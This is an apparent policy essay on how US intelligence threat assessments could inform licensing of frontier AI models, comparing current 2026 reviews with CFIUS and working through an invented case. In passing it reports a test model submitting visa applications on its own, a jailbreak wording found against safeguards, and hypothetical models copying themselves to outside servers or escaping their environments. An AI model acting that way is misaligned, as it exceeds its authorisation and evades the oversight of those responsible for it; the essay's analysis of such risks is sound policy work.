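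The June 12 letter did not strictly contradict the order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The order says only that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the Commerce Department seems to have used a separate law. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a government licence to offer two models to foreigners, while GPT-5.6 was subject only to a request. The critics are right about the practical effect, because a developer with a similar model would still be unwise to release it without asking first. The system lacks a public rule on when developers need permission and what evidence can justify refusing it.

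Without such a rule, outsiders cannot easily tell a security decision from a political one. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute was related to the export controls. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but worries that a president could secretly favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

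### The DNI leads a task force

In late September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on policing their own technology, which Trump called "morally binding". On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

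The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

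It is odd that a group under the head of US intelligence asked science advisers for its main report on risk. Scientists can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but they are less likely to know which groups are trying to make one. ODNI could supply that information separately, though the announcement included no request for it.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the September accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. The system could regularly provide intelligence on misuse, but it would carry information from companies to the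 government, not from intelligence agencies to the people reviewing a model.

Stan also reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The problem was the model's own behaviour, so intelligence about foreign governments would not have helped much. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants in the October 15 meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Four days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the group as focusing on ways to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

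### Proposals for Congress

Several bills would give Congress a larger part in these decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and that a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers transparency and security testing. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and with the President's power to restrict them. Neither organisation's short description mentions a formal role for intelligence agencies.

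Anthropic also wants legislation. While complying with the June 12 order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The Atlantic Council article proposes a more detailed plan, based partly on foreign investment law. CAISI would review models, and CISA would contribute threat data. The Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. In an emergency, the government would have to send a written finding of broad, ongoing harm to the commerce and intelligence committees in Congress within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

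The plan at least specifies where threat information should come from. CISA knows a lot about attacks on American networks, but it is not an intelligence agency and would often have to rely on others to learn what a foreign government intends. Congress would also get reports much sooner than it does from CFIUS, which sends the DNI's analysis to the intelligence committees only after a case is over.

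### Intelligence chiefs with new jobs

The government now uses its intelligence officials differently in the two systems, as far as the public record shows.

| | CFIUS | AI model reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the adversary | The DNI, in a written product | Nobody has a public duty to do so |
| Who studies the weak point | The departments | The NSA, with a classified benchmark, and CAISI in Fable's case |
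| Who can stop the deal or model | The President | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| The DNI's part in policy | None, by law | Chairs the President's AI task force |

The NSA Director's power over covered frontier models departs less from CFIUS practice than it first appears to. Measuring how well a model can hack is a technical job, and the NSA has the experts and classified knowledge to do it. Under the order, labelling a model as covered only brings it into a voluntary programme. But the NSA has reportedly also pushed for a particular response to the danger it measures, namely export controls on Anthropic.

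The NSA may also want to use the models. NSPM-11 directs the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to adopt the most advanced models quickly. In CFIUS cases, Congress kept an intelligence agency's own operational interests out of the threat analysis, but the June order has no similar safeguard.

Clayton's position is a bigger change. The law that bars the DNI from a policy role applies only to CFIUS, so he can lawfully lead the task force. One advantage is that he can take a warning about an adversary straight to the people making AI policy, whereas in a CFIUS case he would have to persuade a voting department to act on it.

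Clayton's role on the task force reduces his independence. If the task force told Trump that the voluntary accord was working, and ODNI's analysts found a month later that a foreign spy service had been stealing models from a company that signed it, Clayton would have to give the President evidence against his own advice. The analysts would know that their boss had a reason to want their findings softened.

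## Putting a threat assessment into an AI licence decision

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model, so the easiest way to show what a threat assessment would add to a licence decision is with a hypothetical case. Congress would probably have to pass a law before such a licence could exist. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of such importance explicitly. However, the White House's March 2026 framework urged Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, according to Reason (2026). New York has set up a state office to regulate large developers, but it could not require the DNI's analysts to assess threats for it.

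### An invented application

This example is an illustration. The developer, the regulator, the deadlines and all the findings are made up.

Northfield, an American company, has trained a model that is very good at hacking. It asks a civilian regulator for a licence to sell access to the model through its own service. Northfield will keep the model's weights in two American data centres and at a rented site abroad. The regulator has 60 days to decide, and the law gives the DNI the first 30 to write a threat assessment, as in a CFIUS case.

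The regulator's engineers test the model first. With its safeguards off, it breaks into seven of ten copies of a water utility's control system. It refuses when the safeguards are on, but after about 40 hours the engineers find a wording that gets past them.

Inspectors then look at how Northfield protects the weights, which fill four terabytes. An intruder in the servers could send them out over a one-gigabit connection in about nine hours. The inspectors propose to cap outgoing traffic at ten megabits a second, which is plenty for text answers. The same theft would then take about 37 days, long enough that somebody would probably notice.

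Meanwhile ODNI puts a set of questions to the intelligence agencies that the engineers cannot answer by testing:

- Which states or groups have tried to steal models from Northfield or its rivals, and how?
- Which of them could beat the security Northfield has now?
- Who wants to do the kind of harm this model could help with, and what is holding them back?
- What can those people already do with other models, including ones anyone can download?
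- How would they get an account, and do any of Northfield's partners, investors or hosting companies have ties to them?
- What do the agencies not know that could change the decision?

The assessment arrives on day 30. Like a CFIUS assessment, it makes no recommendation.

| The DNI's finding | What the regulator does with it |
|---|---|
| A foreign spy service will likely try to steal a leading American model within a year. It has been recruiting technicians at overseas data centres. | Rewrites the condition on protecting the weights |
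| Ransomware gangs want better hacking tools but get most of what they need from models anyone can download. | Checks this, then decides against delaying the release |
| No agency has reports of terrorists using AI to make pathogens, but the agencies have few sources who would know. | Records a collection gap and keeps the biology safeguards it was already going to require |
| One agency disagrees about the spy service, which it thinks would rather copy the model by asking it millions of questions. | Adds identity checks for customers who buy in bulk |

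The analysts put their confidence in the first finding at moderate, because it rests on two sources.

The finding about technicians shows that the inspectors had prepared for the wrong kind of theft. A cap on internet traffic slows down a remote hacker, but it doesn't stop a technician at the rented site from copying the weights onto a few drives and walking out with them. The regulator therefore drafts a new condition that Northfield keep no copy of the weights abroad.

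The regulator explains this to Northfield in an unclassified letter, which mentions insiders at foreign hosting sites but names no country or spy service. Northfield replies that leaving the site would slow its service for customers in that region, and offers to use chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor. The regulator's engineers doubt that the chips would resist attack for long in a state laboratory, so the two sides agree that Northfield will run a smaller, weaker model at the foreign site and the full model only in the United States.

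Interpreting the finding about ransomware also requires the engineers, who run the water utility test on the best downloadable model. That model breaks into six of the ten systems, so holding Northfield's model back for three months would protect few utilities from these gangs. If the downloadable model had broken into none, the same intelligence would have supported the delay, because the gangs would still have been waiting for a model with the abilities of Northfield's.

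On day 60 the regulator grants the licence with conditions. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks a frontier model review should be able to reach this outcome and four others, which are a plain approval, a limited release, a delay of fixed length to get more evidence, and a restriction under a named law. Rasser (2026) makes much the same point about the government's handling of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June in the title of an essay, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

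### A thief who never files an application

The Northfield case runs smoothly partly because it borrows so much from CFIUS, and the two situations differ in ways that matter.

In a CFIUS case, the possible wrongdoer is usually a party to the deal. Officials can question the buyer, bind it with a mitigation agreement, or keep it out of the company if they don't trust it. The spy service in the Northfield case is not the licence applicant. The licence conditions bind Northfield, the potential victim, so they can make the model harder to steal or less useful to a thief, but they cannot change the thief's intentions.

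Refusing the licence would not remove the danger of theft either, because the weights exist from the day training ends. A spy can steal an unreleased model as easily as a released one, or more easily if the developer saves its best security for launch. An assessment of the risk of theft would therefore be most useful before training starts. ControlAI's proposal includes a separate training licence, for which developers must present detailed plans to reduce risk, and the assessment would fit there. A licence that covers only release comes too late to address theft, though it is well timed to address misuse by customers.

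Most of the DNI's assessment of Northfield would apply equally to its competitors, because the same few intelligence services want every leading American model. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power, where regulators describe a likely attacker once and apply the description to every plant.

CFIUS is a much better model for the narrower decision of who gets early access to a powerful AI model. An access list names specific organisations, many of them foreign, and the question is who controls each one. De Mooy calls the list potentially the most consequential part of the current reviews and says that roughly 100 organisations have access under unpublished criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what each organisation does. Such criteria could show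 that a hospital network or a phone company belongs on the list, but they would not reveal that a foreign ministry secretly controls the phone company. The DNI's analysts already look for that kind of hidden control in CFIUS and telecom cases.

Future misusers are the hardest to assess because nobody knows who they are. Analysts can describe types of people and how they have behaved so far, which works tolerably well for hacking. Hersman (*Before the Next Mythos Moment*, 2026) notes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, while real cases of biological misuse are rare. She also cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though the test measured knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon.

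Threat assessments would therefore contain the least information about biology, where one successful attack could kill the most people. A regulator that took a lack of reports as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake that senators suspected in the Dubai ports case. For biology, it should probably base safeguards on what the model can do and use intelligence only to tighten them.

### Harm without an adversary

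Some of the worst things an AI model might do don't require a spy, terrorist or other hostile person. ControlAI wants a regulator to prohibit models that escape their designated environment or improve other AI systems without human direction, and a flaw in training could lead a model to do either. De Mooy raises a different problem, that the risk may come from many AI agents working together, as one agent's error spreads to others through the tools and data they share.

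The three-part CFIUS analysis handles such cases badly. A threat near zero makes the whole risk look small, which would be falsely reassuring about a model that might slip out of its developer's control. The regulator should assess accidents separately and add them to the total:

risk = (threat × vulnerability × consequence) + (chance of an accident × its consequence)

The formula only serves to keep the two separate, since nobody can put reliable numbers into it. In practice, it means that a mild threat assessment should never be enough to get a licence. If Northfield's model had tried to copy itself to an outside server during testing, the regulator should have been able to refuse the application even if no spy service was interested in AI.

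A threat assessment could treat the model itself as the actor, with capabilities and something like intent, though this stretches the word "threat". The evidence would still come from engineers who test the model and examine its inner workings, and the DNI has no special skill at that work. Informants and intercepted messages would not help.

Intelligence is relevant to accidents in one way. If a foreign laboratory lost control of a model and concealed it, American agencies might find out, and an American regulator would want to know before licensing a similar design. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that directs the DNI to study foreign AI, is probably broad enough to cover such incidents.

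### Intelligence about Americans

Most applicants for an AI licence would be American companies, and American intelligence agencies must follow strict rules about Americans. The main source of these rules is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. It protects "US persons", which covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company.

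Under the order, an agency may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under guidelines that the Attorney General has approved. The guidelines allow information such as public material, facts a person has agreed to share, and foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Agencies must use the least intrusive method that will work. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The Defense Department's guidelines, which cover the NSA, also forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. An agency could not keep a file on an American researcher only because she publishes ways around models' safeguards.

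These rules do not stop the DNI from writing about American companies. Ralls, the wind farm company, was American and presumably counted as a US person despite its Chinese owners. So did Digitalsystem, the Californian firm that lost its bid for a telecom licence. The analysts could write about both companies because they were looking for foreign influence over them, which was foreign intelligence.

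That justification would cover little here because Northfield has no foreign owner. Assessing its finances, its managers' politics or the honesty of its safety reports would in effect be domestic investigation. Assessing the adversary instead of the applicant avoids most of this problem. A report on which foreign service is recruiting data centre technicians is ordinary foreign intelligence, and the regulator can use its own powers to examine Northfield.

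Some of the trouble remains. If the spy service has recruited a Northfield engineer who is an American citizen, the most important fact in the assessment is about a US person. Agencies may collect and share it as counterintelligence, but inside the country the case would normally go to the FBI, which might not want the regulator to do anything that would alert the engineer. NSA reports usually replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company" unless the reader needs the name. That would give Northfield little protection, because the regulator would know whose application it was reading about.

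Misuse by Americans is a bigger gap. An Ohio citizen who wants to poison a reservoir is a matter for law enforcement, and agencies that collect foreign intelligence are not supposed to go looking for him. A threat assessment built on their reporting would lean towards foreign dangers even if domestic ones were just as serious. The FBI, which belongs to the intelligence community, could contribute under its own rules, and developers see some domestic misuse on their services. The DNI should at least state that the assessment mostly leaves out misuse by Americans.

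The regulator could use the licence form to ask Northfield for consent to share the company's security records with ODNI, since the order permits collection by consent. But consent isn't very free when a company must give it to stay in business, and Northfield could not consent for the millions of people whose conversations are in its logs.

### Thirty days is the whole window

Executive Order 14409 lets the government have access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If the DNI started an assessment when that access began and took the 30 days allowed in a CFIUS case, the assessment would arrive on the last day, leaving officials no time to use it before the model went to those partners.

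An earlier draft of the order allowed a longer window of 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some people in the industry wanted a shorter one of 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. With a 14-day window, a CFIUS-style assessment would arrive more than two weeks after the decision.

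De Mooy complains that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they run out. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific law. That would protect developers from endless reviews but make a late threat assessment worthless, so the DNI would have to deliver early or the regulator would have to act without it.

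The analysts hardly need the model itself to judge who would steal it. They need to know roughly what it will be able to do, where it will run and who will get it first. The developer knows most of that months before launch. The June order already lets developers approach the government about models still under development, so ODNI could start work then, just as it can start on a CFIUS case before the parties file. If testing later produced an unexpected result, such as an ability to design toxins, the DNI could send a supplement.

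Mark and Scher worry more generally that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. Starting early helps, but developers sometimes change a model a great deal after its main training. De Mooy notes that such changes can alter what a model can do without crossing the computing threshold that triggers a review. An assessment written in March might describe the model inaccurately by June, although its account of who might try to steal the model would still be largely right.

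### Three designs

A licensing law could require the DNI to write a full threat assessment for every model. It could instead require one standing assessment of the threats to all frontier models, with a short update for each application. It could also combine the two approaches, with a standing assessment for all models and a full one for unusual cases.

| | Full assessment per model | Standing assessment plus updates | Both together |
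|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 30 days | A few days per model once the standing text exists | A few days for most models, up to 30 for some |
| Workload | Heavy and repetitive | Light | Moderate |
| Relevance | Best on the applicant's own partners, hosts and investors | Good on thieves and misusers in general, weak on one applicant | Good on both, if officials choose the right cases for full treatment |
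| Secrecy | High, because specific findings expose sources | Lower, because developers can read a general version | Low for most applicants and high for a few |

Workload is a weaker objection to full assessments than one might expect. If six developers each released four covered models a year, the DNI would write 24 assessments, whereas CFIUS received 207 full notices in 2025. But the repetition would wear analysts down, because the reports would all describe the same Chinese and Russian intelligence services, and the few people who understand both espionage and AI would spend their time copying paragraphs. The total could also grow quickly if the regulator counted every substantial update as a new model.

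A standing assessment avoids the copying, and several groups want something like it for other reasons. Hersman argues for a permanent "threat fusion center" to share information between the government and frontier developers, because what the agencies know about hostile groups otherwise stays "locked behind highly classified walls". She lists related proposals from three research organisations, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risk. None of these proposals is a licensing scheme, but such a centre could write the standing assessment and keep it current.

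One wrong assumption in a standing text affects every licence, as the nuclear regulator learned on September 11. The regulator's yearly reviews would be too slow for AI. Reviewing the text every six months seems more reasonable, and each short update could be required to list any judgement in the standing text that no longer holds.

The combined design looks best, mostly because the cases that need a full assessment are fairly easy to recognise in advance. An application would need one if a foreign organisation would host the weights or get early access. It would also need one if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer could not take them back if analysts later found a dangerous user. The same applies if the model has serious abilities in a field that the standing assessment does not cover, or if an agency knows that a particular group is trying to steal from the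 developer.

Northfield's rented site abroad would have triggered a full assessment, so the analysts would have looked at that country and found the recruiting. Under a standing assessment alone, the regulator would have learned of the recruiting only if somebody thought to mention it in a short update.

CFIUS rules do not require basic threat information to include collection gaps or other agencies' views. An AI law should require both in the short updates, even if an update is only two pages long. Telling the regulator that the agencies have not looked at a hosting company, for example, takes one line and might be more useful than anything else in the update.

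### Agencies that want the models

The intelligence agencies would also be customers of the companies they helped to regulate. The White House's NSPM-11 requires the security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave the DNI and the Defense Department 120 days to update their buying procedures so that their people would not lag behind the public. GovExec (2026) reports that the memo also calls for agencies including ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) as one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from".

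This could bias an assessment in either direction. An agency waiting for Northfield's model might play down the risk of theft to get the licence approved sooner. An agency that already has the model might want to delay others' access, especially if it uses the model to break into foreign networks. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials were pushing in May for the government to get first access to new models without any power to block their release, an arrangement that would have been more useful to a customer than to a regulator.

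An agency could also use a threat assessment to take revenge on a developer. Anthropic went to court over the security-threat label that the administration gave it after its dispute with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). A developer in a contract dispute with an agency would have reason to worry about what that agency's analysts were writing.

The best reply is that a threat assessment leaves little room for this kind of bias if it covers only adversaries. For example, the CIA's opinion of Northfield's software has no bearing on whether a spy service is recruiting technicians. An AI law could also copy the CFIUS rule that keeps an agency's own operational interests out of the threat analysis, and require every agency that contributes to an assessment to tell the regulator about its contracts and disputes with the applicant.

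Even with disclosure, analysts can slant an assessment by leaving things out, and the regulator would have no way to notice a report it never received. Congress's intelligence committees might notice the omission if they received the assessments, as they do in CFIUS cases, and had staff with time to compare them with the underlying reports.

### Too many jobs at the NSA

The NSA's position is harder to defend. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* lists several NSA tasks beyond deciding which models are covered. The agency's AI Security Center builds partnerships meant to protect developers from theft. The NSA's Director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. One general is therefore responsible for measuring how well American models can hack, helping to keep them out of foreign hands, and commanding some of the forces that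 would most like to use them.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a good check on technical errors but a weaker one on the department's interests.

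Horizon notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. The NSA has the experts, and its power matters less while the programme is voluntary. But under a licensing law, the "covered" label would determine who needed permission.

In the Northfield case, the civilian regulator does the testing, the DNI signs the threat assessment, and the NSA is one of several contributors. This divides the roles more cleanly, but the regulator would need engineers good enough to disagree with the NSA, and they are expensive and scarce. Much of the intelligence on foreign hackers would still come from the NSA. The duty to report dissent would matter most in this case, because it would let the CIA or the FBI give the regulator a different view.

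### Pressure from above

A President who wants a model released, or a company punished, can pressure the DNI. The Center for American Progress cites Trump's "history of corruption and retaliation" as a reason to distrust the present reviews. The task force that DNI Jay Clayton leads also has a competing purpose. Trump said in the announcement, which Fortune carried, that the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An official with that assignment would be reluctant to sign an assessment that held up the country's best model.

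Gold reported in October that Clayton has had mostly positive reviews in Washington for his work on the task force. Holding both jobs would create the same difficulty for anyone. A licensing law could bar the DNI from leading AI policy, as the CFIUS statute bars the DNI from a policy role on that committee. If Congress thought that went too far, it could require a career official to sign the assessments, with a copy to the intelligence committees on the same day.

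Neither rule would stop a determined President. Two presidents reached opposite decisions on U.S. Steel although the official view of the threat had not changed. But a written assessment can let the people cleared to read it see that the President has overridden it. No such assessment is publicly known to have preceded the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos, and without one there was more room for political pressure than even a flawed assessment process would have left.

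### What Northfield gets to see

De Mooy argues that a developer should receive the decision and a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security. She also wants officials to specify how a developer can get a restriction lifted and to allow appeals to a different authority. The June order meets a small part of this proposal by letting agencies share the classified benchmark's results with developers "as appropriate".

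The courts might not require more. In *Ralls*, the company had a right to the unclassified evidence because it already owned the wind farms, whereas a developer applying for its first licence only hopes to get one. Mark and Scher think due process poses little obstacle to licensing, but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company would have a much stronger claim than a new applicant if the government shut down a model it had already licensed.

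Fairness is easier to manage here than at CFIUS because Northfield wants to keep its weights from being stolen, and so do the analysts. A foreign buyer, by contrast, may belong to the government the agencies are spying on. The more Northfield knows about the people trying to take the weights, the better it can protect them. Some of its staff could get security clearances and read most of the assessment. They might then point out that the rented site had changed owners in the spring, or that the technicians there never had access to the right servers.

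Clearances also bring problems. A start-up may have nobody who holds one, and the government can revoke a clearance, which is awkward for a company that plans to appeal. If the secret finding is about one of Northfield's engineers, the regulator may be unable to tell the company anything until the FBI finishes its investigation.
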